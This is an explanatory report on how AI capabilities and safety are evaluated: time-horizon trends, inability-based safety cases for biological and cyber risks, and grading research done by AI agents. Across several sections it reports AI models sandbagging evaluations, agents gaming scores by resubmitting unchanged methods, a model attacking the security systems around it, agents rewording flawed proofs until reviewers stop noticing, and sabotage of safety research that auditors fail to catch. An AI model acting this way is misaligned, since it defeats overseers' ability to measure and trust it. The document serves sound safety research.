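Naam finds that growth at 80% success from June to October was much slower than the projections. Both findings could be right if agents are learning to complete long tasks some of the time before they can complete short ones reliably. The mix of work also matters, since OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run models for users. As agents improve, researchers may also give them harder work, which would hide some of the progress.

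There is strong evidence that scores on checkable tasks overstate how much ordinary work AI can do. That evidence doesn't establish that AI is improving much more slowly on ordinary work, especially since OpenAI is also estimating success on tasks that are hard to grade.

### What forecasts inherit

Errors in a horizon or its doubling time carry over into forecasts. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Cotra gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The table shows how long it would take to get from there to 167 hours, roughly a month of human work, at three doubling times METR has published.

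| Doubling time | Starting from 5.3 hours | Starting from 12 hours | Starting from 66 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days (since 2024) | 15 months | 11 months | 4 months |
| 131 days (since 2023) | 21 months | 16 months | 6 months |
| 196 days (since 2019) | 32 months | 24 months | 9 months |

Some of these combinations are less plausible than others, because a higher horizon for Opus 4.6 would imply a faster recent trend. The table also assumes that growth stays exponential. METR points out that changing one assumption about future growth in the AI Futures Project's model moves the forecast date of the first automated coder from 2028 to 2050.

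Forecasters have recently been too cautious, even though the measures tend to overstate AI's abilities. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the leading time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, and by March she considered her software forecasts much too conservative. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports a similar underestimate for tasks that models do without writing out their reasoning. The researchers had predicted that horizons on these tasks could exceed seven minutes by 2028, but they estimate that Astra's is probably 15 to 40 minutes. That test suite is nearly saturated too, so the exact figure is uncertain.

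### What policy thresholds inherit

A threshold based on the pace of progress needs reliable measurements of both the recent and the earlier pace. METR estimated that on Anthropic's internal index, the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives the 95% interval as 1.5 to 2.8. METR warned that the index covers easily checked tasks and may exaggerate the real gain. It also warned that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster.

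The estimate also depends on which models it includes. thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that adding recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. He also quotes Cotra of METR as saying that Anthropic appears to have crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy. Naam describes that threshold as AI doubling the pace of progress. If Naam is right, the interval includes values above and below the threshold, even before allowing for the choice of tasks.

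Decisions about individual models also rely on these measurements. METR judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to be a low-risk improvement partly because its horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes fit the trend. The interval around that estimate ran from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes.

A cautious policy could use the upper end of the interval instead of the best estimate. This was practical for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, but for GPT-5.6 Sol the upper end was 40 hours if METR counted cheating attempts as failures and 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work, if it discarded them. Once a test no longer has enough long tasks, a policy based on the upper end could restrict almost any strong model, while one based on the best estimate could miss a dangerous model.

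## Safety cases that rest on showing a system cannot do harm

Developers also use evaluations to decide whether a model is safe to release. The simplest argument for release is that the model lacks the ability to cause serious harm. The evidence is usually that evaluators looked for a dangerous ability and didn't find one, so the argument depends on how well they can detect such abilities.

### The steps of an inability argument

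A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces the formal practice to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965. Engineers start a safety case when development begins and keep revising it until they retire the system.

In *Safety Cases* (2024), Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues divided the safety arguments open to AI developers into four kinds. Developers can argue that a system could not cause a catastrophe even with every restriction removed (inability), that safeguards would stop it (control), or that it could do harm but would not (trustworthiness). They can also rely on the judgement of credible AI advisers (deference). Clymer and colleagues expect developers to move through these arguments in order as systems become more capable.

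*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out an inability argument for cyberattacks. The table follows one of its examples and adds a final step, the margin, from Clymer and colleagues.

| Step | Example | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Risk model | The system helps someone without technical skills to attack critical national infrastructure | The list of risk models includes the easiest routes to serious harm |
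| Proxy tasks | Security puzzles in which the solver has to find a hidden string | A system that fails the puzzles could not give that help |
| Elicitation | Testers refine the prompts, add tools and train the system on worked examples | The system performs as well as it can |
| Result | The score does not lift the user to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice | Help below this level is not dangerous |
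| Margin | The system also fails easier versions of the tasks | Later improvements will not close the gap |

Clymer and colleagues break the inability argument into six claims, all of which must be true for the argument to succeed. If each claim were 95% likely to be true, independently of the others, the chance that all six were true would be only 74%. The system might still be harmless if one claim were false, but the argument would no longer show that it was. For comparison, Clymer and colleagues give 0.1% as an example of an acceptable chance of catastrophe.

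### Where evaluators' limits enter

Evaluators can test only for kinds of attack they have thought of. Goemans and colleagues therefore treat new kinds of attack separately. It may be impossible to write tests for these in advance, so the developer watches for them after release and takes the system offline if necessary. But the harm could happen before anyone responds, and developers have strong incentives not to withdraw a product. They also can't effectively withdraw a model once others have copies of it. Some existing attacks are secret, so evaluators may need a government's help to test for them.

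An argument that a system cannot do harm is stronger when the proxy task is easier than the harm it represents, because a system that fails the easier task would probably fail at the harm too. Passing an easy proxy is much weaker evidence that a system can do the harm. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* describes sceptics who pointed out that no catastrophe followed the launch of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, even though it matched Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. The benchmarks may be easier than real attacks, although safeguards could also explain the absence of a catastrophe.

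If a proxy task requires a skill that the real harm doesn't, a system can fail the test and still be dangerous. Evaluators may not notice this mismatch if they don't know every way of causing the harm. Goemans and colleagues add that commercial pressure could tempt evaluators to choose tasks on which the system does badly.

Testers may also fail to bring out the system's best performance. The strongest method, according to Clymer and colleagues, is to train the system on human demonstrations of the task. But people can demonstrate only the methods they know, and this limit matters more as systems improve. A system that could succeed by another method may not learn from the demonstrations, and testers would wrongly conclude that it lacks the ability. A government attacker might also have better training examples than the evaluators.

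Testing a system too few times can also hide an ability. A system that completes an attack 10% of the time has a 35% chance of failing ten independent tests in a row. An attacker who tried 50 times would almost certainly succeed at least once.

A system could recognise a test and underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Goemans and colleagues considered this very unlikely for the models of 2024. By August 2026, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) listed among its limitations that the company's models might recognise evaluations more often than the company believes. Training a system on good enough demonstrations offers some protection, because the system would have to resist the training to keep hiding its ability.

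### How much a failed search proves

If evaluators find a capability they were looking for, that is strong evidence that the system has it, because they can usually confirm what the system did. If they don't find it, the strength of the evidence that it is absent depends on how likely they were to find it if it existed.

Let π be the chance, before the search, that a system has a dangerous capability, and let d be the chance that evaluators would find the capability if it existed. If they never report one that isn't there, the chance that it exists after they find nothing is

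π(1 − d) / [π(1 − d) + 1 − π]

With π at 30%, the results are as follows.

| Chance that evaluators would find the capability | Chance that it exists after they find nothing |
|---|---|
| 90% | 4% |
| 50% | 18% |
| 10% | 28% |

A widening capability gap can raise π and lower d, because a stronger system is more likely to have the capability and may use methods that its evaluators don't know. If π rises from 30% to 50% and d falls from 90% to 50%, the chance that the system has the capability even though a search didn't find it rises from 4% to 33%.

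If the chance that a system can do harm is 30% before testing (π), and a team has a 50% chance of finding a harmful capability that exists (d), one failed search lowers the chance of harm being possible to about 18%. A second, independent failed search lowers it to about 10%. But if the second team overlooks exactly the same methods as the first, it stays at 18%.

Evaluators who are less capable than a system overall can still be good at finding its capabilities. They can retrain it, run it thousands of times, break a task into parts and use other AI systems to help. But they can't directly measure how well these methods work on capabilities nobody has found. They could train a test system to hide a known ability and see whether another team finds it, but that would measure success only on abilities people already understand.

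### A direct measurement that arrived late

Evaluators can avoid some of the uncertainty about proxies by measuring how much AI helps people in a real laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such trial. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without their safety classifiers. The participants worked on five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence.

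On the main measure, completing the three core tasks, four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). This result does not show that AI made no difference. The 95% confidence interval for the success rate with AI runs from about a quarter of the rate without it to 2.6 times that rate. If AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial of this size would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect.

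Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without it, so they had badly misjudged the difficulty of the tasks. Other results suggest that AI helped somewhat. Of the people with AI, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of those without it, although this difference could be due to chance. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps, a larger share of the AI group reached the step. An analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that AI raised success on a typical task 1.4-fold, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62.

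The trial is good evidence that strong benchmark scores can overstate how much AI helps novices. The models often recommended the wrong genetic sequences and materials, and novices may not have known enough to notice. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model. But 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine, so more skilled users might have gained more.

Gathering this evidence took 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, or about 22,600 hours of participants' time at the average attendance. The laboratory work ended in August 2025, and GPT-5 was available only for its last two weeks. By the time Hong and colleagues published the results in February 2026, all three companies had released stronger models. The researchers warn that their result may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case.

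Repeating the trial for every model would be impractical. Anthropic published its assessments of Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 three weeks apart in September 2026, and the trial's participants spent more than twice that long in the laboratory.

### A network attack that models learned to complete

Automated tests produce results much faster, but they can also quickly stop supporting an inability argument. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, from exploring the network to taking it over. The institute estimates that people would need 20 hours to complete it.

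Until April 2026, no model had finished the attack, and a developer could have cited that as evidence that its model could not carry one out alone. Claude Mythos Preview then finished it in three of ten attempts and completed an average of 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

An average of 16 steps out of 32 can make a system look further from completing an attack than it is. If all the steps were equally hard and one failure ended the attempt, a model with that average would succeed at about 95% of the steps it tried and finish the whole attack about one time in five. Opus 4.6 never finished, so its true chance was probably lower.

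Mythos Preview failed the institute's other simulation, Cooling Tower, which includes industrial control equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary computer network, so the institute cautioned that the failure did not necessarily mean the model was weak at attacking industrial systems. In May, a newer version finished Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts and The Last Ones in six of ten, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*.

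The institute also found that Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens, the units of text that a model processes. A failure within that limit would not have shown that the model would fail with more tokens.

The simulations had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so passing them does not prove that a model could break into any company. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access, but it could not say whether the model could attack well-defended ones. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that the institute is already building tests with active defences. Until a model passes those tests, failures on them could support a narrower inability argument about defended networks.

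### From ruling capabilities out to taking precautions

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards, which it calls ASL-3. The company had not shown that the model crossed the relevant threshold, but could no longer rule it out. According to its *System card* (2025), Anthropic based this decision on trials of whether the model helped people plan to acquire biological weapons, probing by experts, and tests of virology and other biological skills. In a news report reproduced by Longterm Wiki, Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said the model had advised novices more effectively than earlier models.

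The laboratory trial included Opus 4 and found no clear benefit on its main measure, but its results didn't rule out substantial help. They are therefore consistent with Anthropic's claim, which was only that the company couldn't rule out such help.

OpenAI took a similar approach. In June 2025, it announced stronger safeguards as its models approached the "High" threshold for biology in its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. It later wrote in *Strengthening cyber resilience* that it was planning as though each new model could reach High in cybersecurity. In February 2026, it released the first model that it treated as High in cybersecurity.

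The next threshold, "Critical", covers a model that can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without human help, or one that can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on August 7 that the company could not rule out this level for GPT-6 Astra, based on expert assessments and a few days of internal evaluations. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still called the evidence preliminary.

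On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra met the Critical threshold. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing attacks for known flaws, but OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of the answers. The company built a new version of the test from 20 recently disclosed flaws, and Astra found two previously unknown flaws while working on it. In expert-led assessments, Astra also broke out of a well-protected browser and gained full control of a well-protected operating system.

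These attacks are much stronger evidence than a failed search because people can confirm that they work. But OpenAI still had to infer from Astra's success against the tested systems that it could attack "many" critical systems.

The case for releasing Astra then had to rest on safeguards and on the model's behaviour. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a test of attempts to get around its restrictions, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also reported that Astra never attacked the surrounding security systems in tests designed to elicit such attacks, while Sol tried to in 56% of them. Both tests share some of the limits of capability tests, because attackers may find methods the testers did not try.

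Clymer and colleagues nevertheless expect control arguments to work for more capable systems than inability arguments do, partly because testers know how the safeguards work and can refine their attacks. But stronger safeguards can also interrupt legitimate work. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that Astra's protections may do this even when the work is unrelated to cybersecurity.

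### Known weapons but not new ones

Developers still use inability arguments for the most dangerous capabilities. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 22, 2026) treats the model as having reached CB-1, the threshold for help with known chemical or biological weapons. It concludes that the model has not reached CB-2, which concerns new weapons of these kinds.

The conclusion about new weapons rests largely on a comparison with Mythos 5.1. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from that model in Anthropic's evaluations and had not improved on several weaknesses that Anthropic considered disqualifying. Anthropic argues that these weaknesses limit how far Opus 5.5 can replace scarce human experts.

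Such a comparison is reasonable if the earlier judgement was sound and the differences are small, but repeating it is riskier. If a first model has 80% of the ability needed to cross a threshold and each successor is 5% better than the last, the fifth successor will cross it, although no single step looks large. In *Claude Opus 5*, thezvi describes similar reasoning for a model released in July, which Anthropic judged to be below the thresholds that Mythos had not passed.

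The earlier judgements were not clear-cut either. In its assessment of Mythos 5, quoted in *Claude Fable 5*, Anthropic calls the CB-2 judgement "much less clear" than for previous models. Anthropic thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but still placed the model below the threshold.

Part of the difficulty is defining the threshold. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records that the definition once focused on helping moderately resourced teams with expert support. Under the revised version, a model meets the threshold only if it can replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but the new threshold seems harder to meet, since a model could help a moderately resourced team a great deal without replacing its best experts.

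An outside assessment, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, agreed that Mythos 5.1 was probably below CB-2. But it found that the decision depended heavily on the subjective judgements of possibly fewer than ten experts, only three of whom assessed the model's help with chemical weapons. It also estimated that the human participants in one automated biology task had two to ten times the resources Anthropic gave the model. The model might therefore have done better with more resources.

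### Margins, outside testers and reporting standards

Defenders of inability arguments can reply that evaluators need to show only that a system is far below a dangerous level, not find its exact limit. Clymer and colleagues give the example of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. They ask developers to show a large margin because improvements made after release, such as better tools, could make a system dangerous. A cautious threshold also allows for mistakes, because a developer can add safeguards before a system becomes dangerous. Anthropic's decision on Opus 4 is an example of this working as intended.

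A margin below the danger threshold becomes less useful as systems approach it. Clymer and colleagues rate inability arguments as strong for weak systems but poor for very capable ones, since a system that could automate half of all cognitive tasks would probably have some dangerous abilities. Evaluators also need a test that can measure abilities beyond the system's current level. METR's software tasks, for example, cannot reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. For Mythos 5.1, the margin depended mostly on how serious a few experts thought the model's mistakes were, and human graders can miss faults in convincing work.

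Outside testers are less exposed to the developer's commercial pressure and may know methods that its own staff do not. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names METR and Frontier Design among the outside evaluators that tested the model before release. But the outside review of Mythos 5.1 found that Anthropic had disclosed no independent assessment of that model's chemical and biological risks, even though it had given outsiders access to assess other risks. Independent testers would add most when their expertise differs from the developer's, as with a government agency that knows about secret methods of attack.

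Reporting standards make it easier for others to find weaknesses in the evidence. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) presents one for chemical and biological benchmarks, developed in consultation with 23 experts. Under STREAM, a developer states which results would rule a capability in or out, how it elicited the model's best performance, and how often human graders agreed. The developer also reports results under alternative testing conditions, and states what evidence would overturn its conclusion and whether it specified that evidence beforehand.

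If Anthropic had published the model's scores on the biology task at several token budgets, readers could see whether one million tokens were enough. Committing to a fixed threshold before testing would also make later changes easier to judge.

STREAM assesses how well developers report their evaluations, and McCaslin and colleagues state that it does not judge the evaluations themselves. A report could meet every requirement even if the testers had overlooked the method that a stronger system would use. The first version concentrates on benchmarks, while the CB-2 judgement on Mythos 5.1 depended mainly on experts who worked with the model. A similar standard for expert testing would let outsiders examine the evidence that now matters most, including how many experts took part, what they tried and where they disagreed.

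## Judging research done by AI systems

Developers increasingly use AI systems to do research, including research on how to make later systems safe. Evaluations of that research help developers decide what to build or train next, so a grading error can affect future models as well as the score of the system that did the work.

### How a grading error carries forward

An AI system proposes an idea, runs the experiments and writes up the results. A person or another AI system accepts or rejects the work. Developers use the accepted methods to train the next model, which then does more research.

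Suppose AI researchers propose 1,000 training methods, of which 100 work. A judge who recognises 90% of the working methods and wrongly accepts 10% of the others will accept 90 that work and 90 that don't. If a later project relies on three accepted methods picked at random, the chance that all three work is about one in eight.

A flawed measure can do more damage than a flawed result. People still choose most of the measures on which AI researchers try to improve scores. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) warn in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that AI systems will eventually design these measures too. A hidden flaw in a measure would then carry over into all the research that tries to improve scores on it.

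Judging can also become the slowest part of the work. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude writes more of the code.

AI systems can already do some of the checking. In the benchmark CORE-Bench, a model gets the code and data behind a published paper and has to reproduce the results. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, success rates rose from roughly 20% in 2024 to saturation fifteen months later. Somebody still has to judge whether a reproduced experiment was sound, what its result means and whether it matters.

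### Research with a clear score

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested AI agents on a kind of alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as people intend. The agents had to train language models out of ten common faults, including deception, sycophancy and giving in to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions.

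For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, proposed training methods and tried them on a small, publicly available model. Each method had about 30 minutes of training on one processor, and the search lasted up to 48 hours. A separate program then scored the method on three to five benchmarks for that fault. On each benchmark, it calculated

share of gap closed = (new score − old score)/(1 − old score)

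where 1 is a perfect score. The overall score was the geometric mean of these shares. If a method closed 64%, 27% and 8% of the gaps on three benchmarks, it would score 24%, compared with an ordinary average of 33%. A method that failed to improve on even one benchmark would score zero. The program also disqualified methods that clearly reduced the model's general abilities.

For all ten faults, the top-scoring method also beat the original model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. The methods reduced the faults but did not remove them. In tests on sycophancy, for example, the full set-up closed only 23% to 29% of the gap.

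Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers for seven of the faults. After an average of 6.4 hours of searching, the best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven. This comparison favours the AI, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the AI's score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. If 150 equally good methods had random scoring errors, the top score would be about 2.6 standard deviations too high. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and don't treat the result as a direct comparison.

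Automatic monitoring caught 39 cases of cheating by agents among 1,601 methods. In 26 of them, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. Claude Opus 4.8 confirmed these cases, but it also powered the agents, so it may have missed kinds of cheating that it doesn't recognise as cheating.

Another experiment was closer to how a developer would use such research. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, this early version scored 65% on an automated audit of all ten faults, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. Sonnet 5 had used the same audit to guide its search, so the 65% is probably somewhat too high.

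### Research without a clear score

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents questions that no benchmark could settle. The questions came from two unpublished NeurIPS submissions. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was about how to detect when a model that analyses tables is given a different kind of data from before.

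In what Kirgis and colleagues call a shadow evaluation, AI agents worked on questions that human researchers had already spent months studying, and could not look up the findings. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and computing power for experiments. The original researchers then reviewed the agents' papers as they would conference submissions.

The agents did all the engineering. They searched the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People fixed a software bug, extended the deadline and asked for clearer writing. The researchers still rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1.

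Both agents started with ideas much like the authors' but dropped them after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. The agent studying personas planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent.

An AI reviewer read the drafts and never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds. It raised many of the experts' objections, but it mixed serious problems with minor ones, and its verdicts were usually milder than theirs. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, although they needed better experiments. Because both papers were poor, the study can't show whether the AI reviewer would have recognised a good one.

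Kirgis and colleagues repeated the table-data project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software, and saw many of the same failures. Two research questions are still a small sample. The researchers also knew that AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approaches. Some core team members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into a runaway superintelligence, which they disclose as a possible bias. But both papers exceeded the conference's page limit, which is a fault regardless of the evaluators' preferences.

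Developers have also submitted AI-written papers to conferences for blind review. Blind review avoids reviewers' bias against AI, but developers can submit many papers and report only the successes. If each weak paper had a 10% chance of acceptance, a developer who submitted 20 would have an 88% chance of getting at least one accepted.

### Why one kind of success was easier to judge

| | Chen and colleagues | Kirgis and colleagues |
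|---|---|---|
| Task | Reduce a known fault in a model | Answer an open question in a publishable paper |
| Standard of success | Better benchmark scores without a clear loss of general ability | A paper good enough for a leading conference |
| Judge | A program, using benchmarks that people chose beforehand | The authors of the original research |
| Feedback during the work | A score for every method | AI reviews of drafts |
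| What the judge could miss | Harm that no benchmark measures | Merit in an approach the authors would not have taken |

Both studies used Claude Opus 4.8, so a difference between models can't explain the results. The tasks differed in many other ways, including how often the agents received a score, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of having a clear measure.

Chen and colleagues' results were easier to judge because people had already decided which behaviours counted as faults and had built tests for them. The agents only had to raise the scores. In Kirgis and colleagues' study, the agents had to decide what evidence would answer the question, and the reviewers had to judge those decisions.

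The reviewers rated their certainty in their verdicts at 4 and 5 out of 5. This is good evidence that experts can recognise poor AI research in their own field but, like First Proof, much weaker evidence that they could judge research that is better than their own.

### When reviewers stop seeing the flaw

Repeated review can hide errors as well as remove them. *AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn et al., 2026) describes a Google system in which AI agents work on a mathematician's problem and write reports. Several AI reviewers check the logic, references and code, and a report counts as finished only when all of them approve it. The same reviewers stay on from round to round.

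This rule is meant to stop agents from claiming success too early. But when an agent can't fix a flawed argument, it sometimes keeps revising until the reviewers no longer detect the flaw. Zheng and colleagues call this "reviewer-pleasing bias". They consider it relatively rare but give no figure, and they warn that people can also find such arguments hard to untangle.

Part of the problem could be chance, since reviewers who usually catch a flaw may miss it in one of many rounds. Revision makes a miss more likely, because the agent learns from each objection which versions of the flaw the reviewers notice. Approval after many rejections is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. A person could compare the drafts to see whether the agent had answered each objection or only reworded the passage.

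When the agents and reviewers never agree and the reasoning gets worse with each round, the system can mark the work as unfinished and warn the user. A visible failure like this can still be useful. The mathematician Marc Lackenby read a proof that an AI reviewer had rejected, realised how to fill the gap, and settled an open question about finite groups. If the agent had hidden the gap, he might not have known where to look.

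### Measuring how much research AI leads

In September 2026, Anthropic introduced its R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of the company's AI research and development Claude does. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

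Anthropic put 26% of the work at AL4 in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or AL4, and none was at AL5. The company based the index on internal records such as Slack messages and has acknowledged that its own models made the ratings.

The 26% figure depends heavily on where the rater draws the line between close direction and supervision. If the rater mistook 10% of lower-level work for AL4 and made no errors in the other direction, the true share would be about 18%. A constant error rate of that size can't explain the rise since February, because it would have pushed the February figure well above 1%. But the error rate could have grown if more of the work is now close to the line.

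The index doesn't measure how much faster research has become. Even if it measured shares of working time and the AI-led work took people no time, the other 74% would limit the speed-up from that work to about 1.35 times.

To check the index, outsiders would need a random sample of the underlying records from both months. They could rate the work without seeing the model's ratings and ask the staff involved how much direction they had given. They would also have to find out which work leaves no record, and whether a ten-minute task counts as much as a ten-day one. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations, with access comparable to its employees'. That access should be enough for such a check if Anthropic lets the evaluators choose the sample and publish the results.

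AI systems also do most of the monitoring of this work. In August, about 30,000 agents were active at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. According to Mint, a monitoring system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and people see about 50 of them.

### Whether AI can take over alignment research

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) argues that developers have a real chance of automating alignment research safely, but that poor evaluation could prevent it. An AI system might appeal to its evaluators' biases, cheat on their tests, or produce work that they have no idea how to assess. This could happen even if the system had no plan to undermine them.

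Carlsmith points out that evaluators rarely rely on the work alone. A detective may believe a detailed alibi partly because an ordinary suspect could hardly invent one, but a superintelligence could. Likewise, reviewers usually have good reason to think that a human colleague is trying to do honest research, and they have less evidence of this for an AI system. They could gather more evidence by training a system on easy problems and testing it on harder ones that people can still check. Good results would give them some reason to trust the system on problems slightly too hard for people to check.

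Carlsmith is most optimistic about research that people can check with experiments or mathematics. Some of this work aims to improve a number, as in Chen and colleagues' study. Much of the rest resembles ordinary science, where researchers ask whether a hypothesis fits the data and what it predicts. Those judgements are less exact, but scientists have a good record of agreeing on them.

Conceptual research lacks this kind of check. Carlsmith compares it to philosophy and to forecasting the distant future, where people mostly have to think arguments through and progress has been much less clear. He proposes automating empirical work first and using it to test ways of evaluating conceptual work. His goal is limited to AI research as good as that of the best human experts.

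Bowkis and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute doubt that empirical research avoids the problem. An experiment can show that a model lies less often on a test, but researchers still have to judge how well that result predicts what the model would do if it had the power to cause serious harm, because they can't safely give it that power to find out. Training AI on human approval would tend to leave the mistakes that people don't notice.

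Researchers also have to combine many findings into one decision about whether a model is safe. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that share an unnoticed assumption. Suppose a developer starts with even odds that a model is secretly pursuing its own goals, and each paper halves those odds. If the papers were independent, the chance would fall to about 0.1%. But if there is a 20% chance that the shared assumption is wrong, and the papers provide no evidence in that case, the chance is about 10%. A developer who treated the papers as independent would be far too confident, even if each paper was careful and correct given its assumption.

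In most sciences, later work eventually exposes such errors. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment research can't depend on this, because a developer might release a dangerous system before anyone finds the mistake. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Can we safely automate alignment research?* adds that research on making AI more capable eventually faces objective tests, such as revenue. Carlsmith accepts that mistakes in alignment research may do more harm. He is somewhat reassured that companies also need better evaluation to automate other fields, but warns that it could arrive too late.

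Carlsmith's optimism also depends on detecting or preventing deliberate sabotage. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026) found that human auditors barely beat chance at distinguishing deliberately corrupted safety research from sound research.

Chen and colleagues' results support Carlsmith's view that AI can do useful alignment research when experiments provide a clear measure. The results don't resolve the concern raised by Bowkis and colleagues, because people chose the faults and the benchmarks. Chen and colleagues note that new faults may have no benchmark, and that some may appear only after an agent has worked for days. Tests of such faults would be slow, so alignment research could fall behind capabilities research even if AI automated both.

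Bowkis and colleagues suggest measuring how well people can oversee the harder judgements by testing them on tasks where someone else knows the right answer. Non-experts could use AI help to judge work that experts can already assess, or to solve problems that researchers solved after the AI's training data ended. If the non-experts still accepted convincing mistakes, developers would have a specific reason not to rely on the same kind of oversight for research that no expert can judge.
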